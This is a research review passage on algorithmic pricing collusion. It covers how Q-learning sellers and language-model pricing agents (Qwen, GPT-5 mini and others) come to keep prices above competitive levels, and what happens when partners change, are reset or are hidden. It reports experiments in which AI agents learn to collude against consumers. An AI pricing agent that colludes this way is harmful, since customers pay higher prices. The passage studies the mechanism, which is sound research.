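High prices might not depend on any strategy toward the rival. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) show that spontaneous coupling can lead two Q-learners to cooperate even though neither remembers what the other did.

Their example is a prisoner's dilemma between two learners, Alice and Bob. Each has $2 and can invest it in a shared pool or keep it. The pool is multiplied by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the two split it equally. With g at 1.8, each gets $3.60 if both invest and $2.00 if neither does. If only one invests, that learner gets $1.80 and the other gets $3.80. Keeping the money therefore pays $0.20 more than investing it, whatever the other learner does.

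Each learner has just two value estimates, one for cooperating (investing) and one for defecting (keeping the money). It updates only the estimate for the action it has just taken. In the simulations it picks at random 10 percent of the time, so it takes the action it currently rates lower in 5 percent of periods. It therefore updates its estimate for the preferred action 19 times as often as the other. This difference in learning rates produces a cycle:

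1. Alice and Bob both cooperate and earn 3.60. Their occasional experiments with defecting earn 3.80, so their estimates for defecting slowly rise.
2. Alice's estimate for defecting overtakes her estimate for cooperating, and she starts to defect. Bob now earns only 1.80 when he cooperates, and he soon defects too.
3. Both earn 2.00. They are now defecting in 95 percent of periods, so their estimates for defecting fall quickly.
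4. They rarely try cooperating during this phase, so those estimates barely change and remain based mostly on the time when both cooperated. Cooperating soon looks better again, and both return to it at almost the same time.

Alice seldom experiences what cooperating earns while Bob defects. If she did, her estimate for cooperating would fall as well.

Banchio and Mantegazza prove that, when both learners start with the same estimates, this kind of cooperation is possible only if the exploration rate is below 1 − √((2 − g)/g). The limit is 67 percent for g = 1.8 and 18 percent for g = 1.2. Above the limit, all starting estimates lead to permanent defection, and some still do below it. The proof does not cover learners with different starting estimates, but simulations show similar cycles in that case.

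The cycle disappears if a learner updates both estimates equally fast. Suppose that after every period Alice works out what each action would have earned against Bob's actual choice and updates both estimates. Defecting would have earned 0.20 more whatever Bob did, so the gap between her two estimates moves steadily toward 0.20 in favour of defecting. Banchio and Mantegazza prove a general version of this result for games in which each player has an action that is best against anything its opponents do. They use the same reasoning to explain why Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found competitive prices when sellers also learned from the prices they had not charged.

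Coupling probably does not explain most of the extra profit in Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, because sellers without memory reached a Δ of only about 0.12. The slow decline in exploration may be one reason this Δ was so low. In Banchio and Mantegazza's model, learners that explore heavily at first end up defecting, and they could keep defecting as exploration fades. Coupling is more plausible when learners explore little from the start or cannot see their rival's price.

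Arslan and colleagues point out that turnover can break coupling, because learners have to keep meeting for their estimates to stay linked. If Alice changes partners just after she starts defecting, her next partner may still be cooperating. In that case she earns 3.80 again, and her estimate for defecting stays high. Arslan and colleagues also describe a simpler reason to expect lower prices under rematching. A learner with several partners may just be choosing the best reply to their average behaviour, which is more competitive than that of a single settled partner.

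### Learners that never stop exploring

In the original simulations, exploration faded over time, but a program in a changing market may have to keep experimenting. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, study this case in a prisoner's dilemma between two learners that remember the last period. Random experiments eventually push the pair out of any strategy, so Meylahn and Schäfer measure the share of time it spends cooperating.

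Meylahn and Schäfer compare how easily experiments can dislodge two equilibria, one where both learners use win-stay, lose-shift and one where both always defect. Experiments dislodge a strategy by reversing how a learner ranks its two actions in some situation. This is most likely where the learner's values for the two actions are closest, so the equilibrium with the larger minimum gap should last longer. They tested this rule on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, with runs of 200 million periods. The rule predicted well which combinations would lead to mostly mutual defection, but it predicted less reliably which would lead to mostly mutual cooperation.

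The rule predicts competition in the standard duopoly when firms can choose only the Nash and monopoly prices. With very little exploration and δ at 0.95, the smallest gap, measured in one period's profit, is about 0.078 for win-stay, lose-shift and 0.105 for constant defection. No discount factor below 1 reverses the order, and more exploration makes cooperation even less stable. The 41 percent of pairs that learned win-stay, lose-shift in den Boer and colleagues' simulations may therefore be stable partly because exploration ended. This calculation is for a market with two prices and may not hold for one with 15.

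The same work suggests that a reset would have no lasting effect. Meylahn and Schäfer conjecture that, if the learning rate is low enough, the long-run share of time spent cooperating does not depend on the learners' starting values. Their simulations support this for many settings, even when learners start with the values of a particular equilibrium. With other settings, however, the starting values still mattered after 200 million periods, so a reset could affect prices for longer than most firms would care about.

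### What each explanation predicts

The table applies the three explanations to the different kinds of partner change and to hidden rival prices. Many entries are inferences from the models, which mostly assume that the same two learners stay together.

| Change | Incentives | Habits that fit one partner | Spontaneous coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers meet after training | High prices can survive if both start high and expect to meet again | Prices fall unless the habits happen to match; further learning may restore them | No immediate change for learners without memory; prices may shift as they learn from each other |
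| Rematching during training | The monopoly price can survive until ρ exceeds about 0.59, or longer with community enforcement | Habits specific to one pair have less time to form; a shared habit could keep prices high | Prices are lower because the learners' estimates no longer move together |
| A newcomer replaces one seller | High prices can survive if the newcomer understands the market and expects to stay | The newcomer may learn its partner's habits, especially if the partner has stopped learning | Prices may fall until the new pair's estimates become linked |
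| One or both sellers are reset | Firms that look ahead can choose rules that restore high prices | After a full reset of both, they must form new habits, perhaps at another price; resetting one is like bringing in a newcomer | High prices may return, depending on exploration and the new starting values |
| Rival prices are hidden | Prices fall to the Nash level unless sellers can detect cuts from their own sales | A change of partner matters less because sellers cannot respond directly to the rival's price | High prices can persist because the mechanism does not require sellers to see each other's prices |

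## Trained agents matched with strangers

If high prices depend on strategies fitted to one partner, prices should collapse when trained sellers meet strangers, even if nothing else about the market changes. Tests with Q-learners mostly confirm this, although high prices can return if the sellers keep learning.

### What happens when the partners change

Calvano and colleagues tested whether a firm could train its program offline and have it collude as soon as it went live. They took sellers that had settled on a strategy, matched them with new partners, switched off random exploration and let them keep updating their tables. The average Δ fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. Little of the original gain remained, since two sellers would score 0.12 just by charging the lowest available price above the Nash price.

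At first the sellers kept trying prices that had worked with their old partners. When a price earned less than the table had estimated, its entry fell and the seller switched to another, so the pair kept experimenting even without random exploration. Profits then recovered. Relearning took roughly 40,000 periods, less than a tenth of the original training time, and ended with a Δ somewhat below 0.85. With exploration switched back on, the sellers returned to their original level of collusion.

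Because these sellers were already relearning, the test does not show what their old tables could achieve without further learning. Eschenbaum and colleagues therefore froze the tables, so that each seller always charged the price rated highest in its table. Between training and testing, they varied the sellers' costs and the random seed, the number that fixes the computer's sequence of random choices. They trained 250 pairs at each of eight cost levels, with 20 possible prices. The average Δ in training was between 0.70 and 0.87.

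In the simplest test, the two sellers came from training runs that differed only in the random seed. They earned about the Nash profit on average, in the first 1,000 periods and after their prices had settled again. When the new rival also had a different cost from the old one, Δ was 72 percent lower than in training. Δ fell less when the cost differences were larger, but mainly because the lower-cost seller did well.

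*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, an audit of the standard market, repeats the frozen swap on a larger scale, with 1,024 pairs, each trained for two million periods, and 2,000 random matchings between them. The audit's average index, calculated from prices, fell from 0.669 to 0.134. The average price fell from about 1.78 to 1.53, and in 7.4 percent of the matchings it was below the Nash price.

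The average price overstates how well the strangers did. Many charged the lowest price available, while others charged prices scattered over a wide range above it. If one seller charges 1.43 and the other 1.64, the price index is about 0.14, but the sellers earn 0.28 and 0.18, and Δ calculated from their profits is only about 0.06. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) reports a smaller test with sellers from 12 trained pairs, in which most frozen strangers earned less than the Nash profit.

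### Why agreeing on the price is not enough

When the audit matched sellers from different pairs that had settled at the same price, the index fell just as far, to 0.138. Being used to different prices is therefore not the main reason strangers fail.

The strangers' starting prices explain the collapse. If two frozen sellers have both learned to stay at 1.78, and both begin at 1.78, they will stay there, because that is the one situation each seller's table handles well. But the audit averages over all 225 possible pairs of starting prices. From almost any other start, the two sellers have to reach 1.78 using rows of their tables that each learned with a different partner. The collapse therefore shows that strangers cannot reach a high price together, but not that they would abandon one they already shared.

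Eschenbaum and colleagues traced these routes for individual pairs of sellers. In one pair, some starting prices led to the high price and others led elsewhere. In another pair that had settled at the same high price, every starting price led back to it. When the researchers matched one seller from each pair, prices could settle at several levels, none of which was the price both sellers had charged before. Machine learning researchers call this overfitting, which means that a program has learned details of its training situation that don't carry over to a new one.

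The problem isn't limited to matches with other trained sellers, because most rows of a table reflect so little experience. In the audit, the agents' average index against nine opponents that followed fixed rules was 0.155. Even against an opponent that always charged the monopoly price, it was only 0.22. A fall in profits after a swap may therefore reflect a general effect of facing a new opponent as well as the loss of a particular partner, and Arslan and colleagues' swap test cannot separate the two.

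Adding more prices makes experience even scarcer. With training held at two million periods, the average index in the audit fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.23 with 200. A table for 200 prices has eight million cells, so a seller cannot visit half of them. Nearly every pair ended up at a price of about 1.58, the best fixed price against a rival that picks at random. These sellers may have learned little beyond what their starting tables contained. If so, changing their partners would probably make less difference, but the audit did not test this.

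### Whether the learned responses deter price cuts

The audit also tests whether punishment was holding prices up in the original pairs. Its forced-deviation test gives the familiar result: both prices recover in 1,006 of the 1,024 pairs, and the price cut loses money in 92 percent of them. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* then runs further tests on the same frozen tables, and their results are much harder to reconcile with a learned threat.

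In one test, the researchers forced a seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs, the rival cut its own price in response, from 1.78 to about 1.51 on average. Epivent and Lambin had already found such price wars after price increases. This result is not decisive, because a punishment scheme could penalise any departure from the agreed price. But the response makes little commercial sense, since a seller that cared only about current profit would have charged about 1.66.

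A return to the old price after a cut is not evidence that the sellers treat the cut as a breach. In 914 pairs, prices end up at the same prices from all 225 starting points, so they would return after any disturbance. Even pairs of tables filled with random numbers return to their old prices 70 percent of the time, though they take almost three times as long.

The agents also fail to respond sensibly to a real threat. The researchers matched each of the 2,048 agents with an opponent that played grim trigger, and started both at a high price. The agent only had to leave its price unchanged to keep both prices high. Instead, 77 percent undercut the opponent within four periods and set off permanent punishment. The researchers could write working punishment rules by hand into a table of the same size, so the table's format does not explain the failure.

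The most important test measured how much an agent could gain by undercutting its partner. For each agent, the researchers calculated the best possible strategy against its partner's frozen table, taking into account all of the partner's reactions. On average, this strategy earned 17.5 percent more than the agent's existing one. The single price cut in the forced-deviation test was unprofitable because the agent immediately returned to its old strategy, but an agent that planned several steps ahead could gain. Both agents had already found their best strategy in only one pair.

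This conflicts with the finding that about half of the original sessions ended in an equilibrium. According to the audit, the results differ because the original check covered only one price change at a time, after which the seller returned to its own strategy. Calvano and colleagues, however, describe their check as a comparison with the best response to the rival, which doesn't quite match the audit's account. Training also differed, but when the researchers retrained five pairs using the original stopping rule, the best plan still earned 10.4 percent more on average.

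If the audit is right, the equilibrium figures are no longer a good answer to den Boer and colleagues, because they would show only that a single price cut is unprofitable, not that every form of undercutting is. However, the five retrained pairs are a small sample, and the calculation gives the undercutting seller complete knowledge of a rival that never learns, whereas a real rival would probably adjust while it was losing money. The results suggest that sellers keep prices high mostly because they never discover a profitable way to undercut.

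### Simpler programs that can collude with strangers

A program with less information can be better at keeping prices high with a new partner. Eschenbaum and colleagues repeated their experiment with sellers that could see only their own last price. This reduced the table from 400 rows to 20, and a stranger's price could no longer put the seller in an unfamiliar situation. At the higher cost levels, the sellers still reached a high Δ in training, and it hardly changed when they were matched with strangers after their tables were frozen.

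These sellers cannot be punishing each other, because they never see what the other charges. A rival that understood this could undercut them, and they would not respond while their tables stayed frozen. Sellers that kept learning after the swap earned less than they would have with frozen tables. The high price therefore persists when partners change, but it may not if a rival looks for a better strategy.

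Firms would still need to choose compatible designs. Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that the main danger may come before the programs meet, if competing firms coordinate on how to build them. Firms could do this without training their programs together, for example if their pricing specialists shared a view of the best way to set up a pricing program.

### Choosing a program for an unknown rival

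In the swap tests, the researchers decide which programs meet. Luo and colleagues instead ask which programs firms would choose if they knew their rival would be a stranger. They call this choice a meta-game, a game in which each move is to choose a strategy for another game.

Each firm chooses a trained table and a rule for adapting it. To create the tables, the researchers trained 500 pairs of Q-learners and sorted the resulting 1,000 sellers by two measures. The first is how much a seller earns with its training partner. The second is how much it earns against an opponent that plays the best reply to it. This gives three types:

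- Less colluding sellers earn little with their training partner but are fairly hard to exploit.
- Colluding sellers earn a lot with their training partner but do badly against a best reply.
- Robust colluding sellers do well on both measures.

The adaptation rule is a learning rate of 0.5, 0.05 or 0.005. Adding a randomly filled table that learns at 0.5 brings the number of options to ten. The researchers drew a table for each option, played the options against each other from many starting prices, and recorded the profits. They never matched a seller with its own training partner. They then looked for equilibria among the options.

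The table shows the main results. Δ is an average over the whole run. It is approximate because it is calculated from the rounded profits that Luo and colleagues report.

| Costs and length of play | What firms choose in equilibrium | Average Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Both costs 1, 10,000 rounds | Both choose colluding sellers that learn fast | 0.5 |
| Both costs 1, 10,000 rounds | A mix, about half fast colluding sellers and half robust ones | 0.35 |
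| Both costs 1, 3,000 rounds | Mostly robust sellers that learn slowly | 0.2 |
| Both costs 0.8, 10,000 rounds | Mostly robust or less colluding sellers that learn slowly | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Costs 1 and 0.8, 10,000 rounds | The low-cost firm mostly chooses a less colluding seller, the high-cost firm a robust one | Collusion does not last |

With equal costs of 1, prices rise over time, and Δ reaches about 0.7 in the first equilibrium and 0.5 in the second by the end of 10,000 rounds. If sellers reprice every 15 minutes, as some do on Amazon, 10,000 rounds take a little over three months. Firms that expect to meet strangers may therefore still choose programs that lead to high prices, and prices may rise much sooner than the original training times suggest.

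The best learning rate depends on the seller's starting table. A colluding seller is easy to exploit, so it needs to learn fast enough to stop losing money. A robust seller already has a good strategy, which fast learning would overwrite. With only 3,000 rounds, firms have less time to correct a bad start and do better if they start with a robust seller. Collusion also weakens when the starting tables contain lower estimates of future profit, which Luo and colleagues interpret as a firm's belief that its rival is unlikely to cooperate.

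Unequal costs matter far more here than in the original simulations, where sellers could not choose how to compete. When it can choose, the low-cost firm earns more by pricing aggressively than by helping its rival keep prices high.

The exact equilibrium is fragile. When the researchers compared only colluding and robust sellers over a finer range of learning rates, the colluding ones dropped out and Δ in the new equilibrium was around 0.4, so prices were still high but lower than before. The study also uses "rational" in a narrow sense. A firm can choose the best of ten Q-learning options, nine of which come from pairs that had trained together, but it cannot choose an entirely different kind of program.

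Luo and colleagues ran a similar test with language-model agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Before meeting a stranger, an agent received either no history or a record of earlier play with another opponent. Some agents were also given advice, such as predicting the other seller's strategy and responding to it. Each match lasted 50 rounds, and agents could choose from only four prices.

Agents with no history mostly priced competitively unless play began at a high price. This differs from what Fish and colleagues found with a similar prompt and older models. Two of the six options the researchers compared were equilibria with nearly full collusion, and in both the agent had a history of play with an opponent that rewarded cooperation. One of these agents could restore high prices after a long period of competition by repeatedly offering a high price until some partners followed.

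Experience with one partner can therefore help a language-model agent collude with another, whereas a frozen Q-table is almost useless with strangers. The model may draw a general lesson about cooperation from a written history and apply it to new partners. But two agents can find the same high price much more easily with four prices instead of 15, and the result comes from one model and a few selected prompts.

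### How long prices would stay low

For Q-learners that keep learning, the effect of turnover depends on how often their partners change relative to how fast the learners relearn. Sellers that reprice every five minutes get through 40,000 periods in under five months, while those that reprice every 15 minutes need about 14 months. If a firm replaced its program with another trained one every year, prices would be high for most of the year in the five-minute market, but sellers in the 15-minute market might never finish relearning before the next change.

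The simulations don't show how often real firms change their programs or whether firms let the programs keep learning after release. Eschenbaum and colleagues consider relearning too slow to be practical in a live market. Calvano and colleagues are less dismissive because relearning is much faster than starting again, which suggests that offline training has some value. A firm also has a reason to accept the delay if it expects to keep the same rival for long enough afterwards.

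We also don't know whether software vendors would prepare their programs for strangers. The Q-learners in these studies each trained with a single partner, which is about the worst preparation for facing a different one. A vendor could train a program against many rivals or give it a simpler table, and might do so just to make the program's profits more reliable. A vendor that supplied both sellers could avoid the problem by giving them programs that had trained together. In the experiments by Luo and colleagues, such pairs reached a Δ above 0.8 with little or no further learning.

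## A randomised experiment on keeping or changing partners during training

In a September 2026 preprint, Arslan and colleagues randomised which sellers kept the same partner and which changed partners while still learning, whereas the swap tests change partners only after training. Keeping one partner clearly raised profits, even among sellers that could not see each other's prices and so could not punish a price cut.

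### How the experiment works

Each agent combines a Q-table with a small language model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters. Both score the possible prices and the agent adds the scores, but the table's scores carry so much weight that they determine the price. During development, Arslan and colleagues had trained the language model alone in many configurations and never saw it collude. The main results are therefore about Q-learning.

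The market is the standard one, with 33 possible prices from 1.34 to 2.06. The table is much smaller than usual. Each seller's last price is sorted into one of four ranges, which gives 16 situations with a row for each, and five more rows cover sellers with no history or a hidden rival. Four agents compete in pairs across sixteen markets at once. Each agent sells in eight of them and records what it learns from all eight in one table. A run lasts 8,000 rounds, or about four weeks if sellers reprice every five minutes.

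Arslan and colleagues vary three things:

- Each agent keeps one partner throughout, or changes partners at random after each episode of about 50 rounds.
- The agents see their rival's past prices, or they see only their own.
- The agents can send each other short messages, or they cannot.

The messages were a poor test of communication. In a check on trained agents, only about one message in fifty differed from the rest, and the language model that reads them has almost no influence on the price.

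Arslan and colleagues ran each of the eight combinations once in each of five blocks, for 40 runs in total. After every 1,000 rounds, they froze two pairs, let their prices settle without exploration, and calculated Δ from the profits. The main outcome is the average Δ over these eight checkpoints.

Arslan and colleagues registered their hypotheses, statistical tests and number of runs on 8 September 2026, before the first of the 40 runs. The registration is still under embargo, so outsiders cannot yet compare it with the preprint. Only four tests count as registered. The other results are either exploratory, meaning they come from additional experiments (mostly with written predictions), or post hoc, meaning the researchers thought of the analysis after seeing data.

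### How much one partner raises profits and prices

In the registered primary test, keeping the same partner raised Δ by 0.27, with a 95 percent interval of 0.20 to 0.35. The experiment had twenty pairs of runs that differed only in whether partners changed, and Δ was higher with the same partner in all twenty. Such a result would be very unlikely if changing partners made no difference (p = 0.0003).

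| Rival's prices | Messages | Δ with the same partner | Δ with changing partners | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | No | 0.673 | 0.467 | 0.206 |
| Visible | Yes | 0.697 | 0.399 | 0.298 |
| Hidden | No | 0.534 | 0.257 | 0.277 |
| Hidden | Yes | 0.523 | 0.209 | 0.314 |

Pairs settled at a higher price when agents kept the same partner than when partners changed. The difference was 0.17 of the distance between the Nash and monopoly prices (post hoc), or about 0.08 on a unit cost of 1. Every agent's table initially favours the best fixed price against a random rival, which gives a Δ of 0.39. When rival prices were hidden, Δ rose above this starting level for agents with one partner and fell below it for agents with changing partners. Part of the difference therefore comes from turnover lowering prices, and only part from lasting partnerships raising them.

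Customers gained less from changing partners than the drop in profits would suggest. Late in training, with hidden prices and no messages, consumer surplus (what customers would have been willing to pay beyond the price) was 0.63 with changing partners and 0.54 with the same partner. As a share of the distance between competition and monopoly, this gap is smaller than the gap in profits. One reason is that rematched pairs settle on more unequal prices, which leaves customers worse off at a given level of joint profit. These figures are exploratory and come from four of the five blocks.

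### The effect lasts when prices are hidden

By the end of training, the estimated effects of keeping one partner had diverged between the two visibility conditions. Keeping one partner raised Δ by 0.52 (0.42 to 0.62) when rival prices were hidden. When they were visible, the difference was 0.15 (−0.13 to 0.46), an interval that includes zero. Both comparisons are post hoc. With visible prices, much of the registered effect may therefore reflect how quickly prices rise rather than their final level.

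Longer exploratory runs support this reading. Arslan and colleagues trained the agent's Q-table without the language model for a million rounds, and trained a separate plain Q-learner for the same number. Neither run included messages.

| Learner after a million rounds | Rival's prices | Δ with the same partner | Δ with changing partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own table | Visible | 0.86 | 0.79 |
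| The agent's own table | Hidden | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| Plain Q-learner | Visible | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Plain Q-learner | Hidden | 0.68 | −0.09 |

Sellers that can see their rival's prices evidently learn to price high even when their partners keep changing, but it takes them longer. That delay could still matter to customers, since a million rounds take more than nine years at one price change every five minutes. When prices are hidden, changing partners keeps profits near the Nash level for the whole period.

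Punishment cannot explain the high prices in the hidden condition, because a seller cannot respond to a price cut it cannot see. Most of these pairs are not in equilibrium either. In a post hoc analysis, a cut of four price steps would have raised the seller's profit immediately and drawn no response in 80 percent of the tests on pairs with a lasting partner. An audit that looks only for retaliation would miss these prices, but a regret audit, which looks for profitable choices a seller failed to make, would flag most of them.

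It is less clear why the effect lasts longer when prices are hidden. Hiding the rival's price limits what the sellers can observe, but it also reduces the number of situations in the table, which changes how difficult it is to learn.

### Separating punishment from ordinary competition

The second registered hypothesis was that agents with a lasting partner would learn to punish price cuts more. To test this, Arslan and colleagues force one seller to charge four price steps less than its rival. They count as punishment only the part of the rival's response that exceeds a short-sighted seller's response, whereas the usual test counts the whole response.

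Suppose, for example, that two sellers have settled at 1.70 and one has to cut its price by four steps, to about 1.61. If the rival also goes down to 1.61, the usual test counts the whole drop of 0.09 as punishment. But a short-sighted seller's best price is 1.57 against 1.70 and 1.53 against 1.61, so it would also have cut its price, by about 0.04. The correction subtracts this amount and counts only the remaining 0.05 as punishment.

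Arslan and colleagues calculate the correction in two ways because a competitor may adjust slowly, once assuming that it responds to its rival's last price and once assuming that it responds to an average of recent prices. They accept a result as punishment only if it passes both versions. None of the 192 simulated combinations of slowly adjusting but harmless sellers passed both, while a seller playing grim trigger passed easily.

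The correction removed 48 percent of the apparent punishment in the condition where it was largest, and 51 and 71 percent in two others. In the remaining condition with visible prices, the rival lowered its price by less than a short-sighted competitor would have. These figures include the 43 percent of tests in which the rival could not detect the cut, because the table groups prices into four ranges and the lower price stayed in the same range. When Arslan and colleagues excluded these tests in a post hoc analysis, ordinary competition accounted for between a third and a half of the apparent punishment in the first three conditions.

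The registered test was inconclusive. Keeping one partner raised corrected punishment by 1.48 under one version of the correction and 1.36 under the other, measured in price steps summed over the following rounds. Both intervals include zero and extend beyond 4, the smallest effect that Arslan and colleagues had decided would matter. The test had only about an even chance of detecting an effect of that size. When they repeated three runs on another machine with different seeds, Δ changed by less than 0.04, but the punishment estimate in one run went from 0.4 to −2.8.

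Better-trained Q-learners can pass a punishment test that corrects for how a short-sighted seller would respond to a rival's price cut. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, calculate that such a seller would lower its own price by 0.29 to 0.44 times the rival's cut. Their Q-learners, trained for millions of periods, lowered theirs by 1.3 times the cut, and the seller that had cut first lost money. Training time may explain much of the contrast. After a million rounds with visible prices, nine of the ten groups of agents that Arslan and colleagues trained also showed the usual punishment pattern, although this result was not corrected for the short-sighted response.

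Further runs also suggest that the plain Q-learner may learn some punishment when it keeps the same partner. In an exploratory analysis of 25 additional blocks with visible prices, the increase in punishment passed only one version of the correction after a four-step cut, but passed both after a nine-step cut. The main experiment's failure to find punishment is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

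Even a response that remains after the correction may not protect a high price. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that algorithms can also settle on outcomes worse than Nash and penalise departures from them. Q-learners also do not necessarily behave like the competitor assumed in the correction. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, the correlation between trained sellers' responses and the short-sighted best reply averaged only 0.18, and for some sellers it was strongly negative. The correction therefore shows how much of a response competition could explain, but not whether competition caused it.

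### Why one partner makes a difference

Arslan and colleagues suspected spontaneous coupling, in which the value estimates of two learners rise together without any threat. To test this, they used a plain Q-learner with the same table. It reproduced the main effect, with a difference in Δ of 0.36 in five blocks and 0.31 in 25 further ones, all of them positive. They then changed the design in ways that should weaken or strengthen coupling. These tests were all exploratory.

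| Change to the design | Prediction | Effect of keeping one partner on Δ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents instead of four | No effect | −0.03 (−0.07 to 0.02) | Held |
| Agents also learn from prices they did not charge | No effect, and profits near Nash | −0.04 (−0.07 to −0.01) | Effect disappeared, but Δ stayed around 0.3 |
| Eight agents instead of four | At least as large as with four | 0.40, against 0.36 | Right direction, but intervals overlap |
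| At least 5 percent random exploration throughout | Smaller | 0.26, against 0.36 | Right direction, but intervals overlap |

In the test with two agents, re-pairing always produces the same pair, but it still changes when episodes end and what history a seller starts with. Prices did not fall in this test, so these side effects probably do not cause the main result.

Banchio and Mantegazza found that coupling stops when a learner updates all its estimates equally fast. One test therefore had agents also learn from prices they did not charge. The effect of keeping the same partner disappeared, as predicted, but profits stayed well above the Nash level, so something else must have been keeping them up.

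The plain Q-learner also shows how little turnover is needed. In 25 blocks, Arslan and colleagues varied the probability that agents change partners at the end of an episode:

| Probability of re-pairing after an episode | Δ with visible prices | Δ with hidden prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.19 |

A re-pairing probability of 0.25 per episode already has the full effect. Since each episode lasts 50 rounds, sellers are re-paired about once every 200 rounds, a probability of 0.005 per round. Patient, fully rational sellers could keep the monopoly price until the per-round probability exceeded about 0.59, which is more than a hundred times higher. Turnover in this experiment therefore cannot have lowered prices by making the threat of future punishment too weak. The hidden-price results also support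 this conclusion, because there was no threat of punishment in that case.

One set of runs, affected by a coding error, suggests that the number of partners matters more than how long each partnership lasts. The program drew the starting pairs separately in each market and then kept them, so each agent had about three permanent partners at the same time. Compared with full rematching, Δ was 0.05 higher (−0.07 to 0.17) in these runs and 0.23 higher (0.13 to 0.33) with one permanent partner. Each comparison rests on five blocks, and the first interval is too wide to show that three permanent partners are equivalent to constant rematching. But a seller that competes with different rivals in several markets might price lower even if those rivals never change.

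Coupling could explain this result, because a table that learns from three partners cannot move closely with any one of them. A simpler explanation, that a seller with several partners learns the best reply to their average behaviour, fits equally well. To distinguish the two, Arslan and colleagues compared the agents' tables. With hidden prices and no messages, the correlation between tables was 0.17 higher for lasting partners than for agents that had not been partners. There was no such difference among rematched agents.

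This evidence weakened in the 25 further blocks. With hidden prices, the correlation was 0.036 for partners and 0.017 for agents that had never met, so about half of the similarity did not come from partnership. Arslan and colleagues had predicted a correlation close to zero for agents that had never met. Coupling remains a plausible explanation of the hidden-price results, but the experiment does not establish it.

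### Swapping partners after training

In another registered test, Arslan and colleagues took agents that had kept one partner throughout training, froze their tables, and paired them with agents from the same run that they had never faced. The average Δ fell by 0.18 (0.08 to 0.28). It fell by 0.33 when rival prices were visible and by only 0.02 when they were hidden. With prices hidden, a frozen seller cannot react to a different rival. Eschenbaum and colleagues similarly found that new partners had no effect on sellers that saw only their own last price.

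The natural way to test whether a lasting partnership makes agents do even worse against strangers than they ordinarily would is to compare them with agents that changed partners during training. Swapping partners among the agents that had changed partners made almost no difference when the swap was within a run, but those agents had already met, so this didn't test how they do against strangers.

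In an exploratory test, Arslan and colleagues matched plain Q-learners with agents from other blocks. When prices were visible, Δ fell by 0.28 for agents that had kept one partner and by 0.18 for agents that had changed partners. The difference of 0.10 has an interval of −0.07 to 0.26, so the test cannot establish that a lasting partnership adds to the loss. Most of the loss may come from facing any unfamiliar agent. Training with three possible partners also gave the agents that had changed partners little protection against a rival from outside the group.

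### When a language model sets the price

In exploratory experiments, Arslan and colleagues gave the language model more control. When they reduced the table's weight so that the model overrode it in about half of the settled cases, keeping one partner still raised Δ by 0.20, but both groups earned less. Agents with one partner ended at about the starting level of 0.39, and those with changing partners fell to 0.20. When the language model trained without a table, Δ was 0.18 with one partner and 0.11 with changing partners, so there was little extra profit for changing partners to remove.

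Those low profits may depend on the kind of training partner. Tran and Yu trained a similarly small model, Qwen3-0.6B, by reinforcement learning. It also ended close to the Nash price when it trained against copies of itself. When it trained against a rival that copied its last price, it learned to charge about the monopoly price but did not respond to price cuts. It learned to match cuts when its training rival often undercut it. Copies of either of these last two models charged about twice their cost when they faced each other. Only the copies trained against the undercutting rival made a 10 percent price cut unprofitable, and they did so in only four of nine training runs.

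Arslan and colleagues also tested larger language models without training them in the market. Each agent's prompt contains its own last 30 rounds and an instruction to choose a price that maximises long-run profit, but does not mention that the rival may change. Each run lasts 500 rounds, and in the changing condition every agent gets a new partner every round. The table shows average Δ over the last 100 rounds.

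| Model | Rival's price in the prompt | Same partner | New partner every round | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | No | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, repeated | No | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | No | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | No | 0.97 | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| OLMo-2 7B | No | 0.84 | 0.84 | −0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Yes | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, repeated | Yes | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
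| Qwen2.5 14B | Yes | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.09 |

The first result with the 7B model and no rival price contradicted the prediction that the difference would be below 0.10. Arslan and colleagues had set that limit because Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that models trained against varied partners learn to work out the best reply to each one from the history of play. A model with this ability should adapt quickly to a new partner, but the models in the pricing test had no such training.

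The large differences for Qwen arise partly because an agent that meets a new rival every round has a history that mixes several rivals' behaviour. When the prompt included only rounds with the current partner, Δ in the changing condition rose from 0.04 to 0.25, which closed about half the gap. The rest could come from repeated contact with one partner, although the rounds in the filtered history were also older.

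These tests provide weaker evidence about the mechanism than those with Q-learners. The prompt omitted the rival's price, but an agent could calculate it from its own price and sales. With a new partner every round, the rival that a seller undercuts cannot retaliate in the next round. Four patient sellers could in theory still keep prices high through community enforcement, but they would have to punish partners that had not undercut them. Weaker incentives could therefore explain part of the fall if the agents recognised from their history that their partners kept changing. An earlier version changed partners only every 20 rounds and showed the rival's price. The difference was 0.08 in the first five blocks and −0.07 in the next ten.

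Mistral's model and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo priced high whether or not their partners changed. Arslan and colleagues did not check whether either model was responding to the market, but they did check the 14B Qwen model, which priced close to Nash against a rival that always charged the Nash price. Without such a check, a high price may just reflect how a model processes the numbers in its prompt. When Tran and Yu multiplied all prices and costs by ten, which should leave Δ unchanged, the relative price level changed in six of the seven prompted setups they tested.

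## Replacing or resetting language-model agents that already collude

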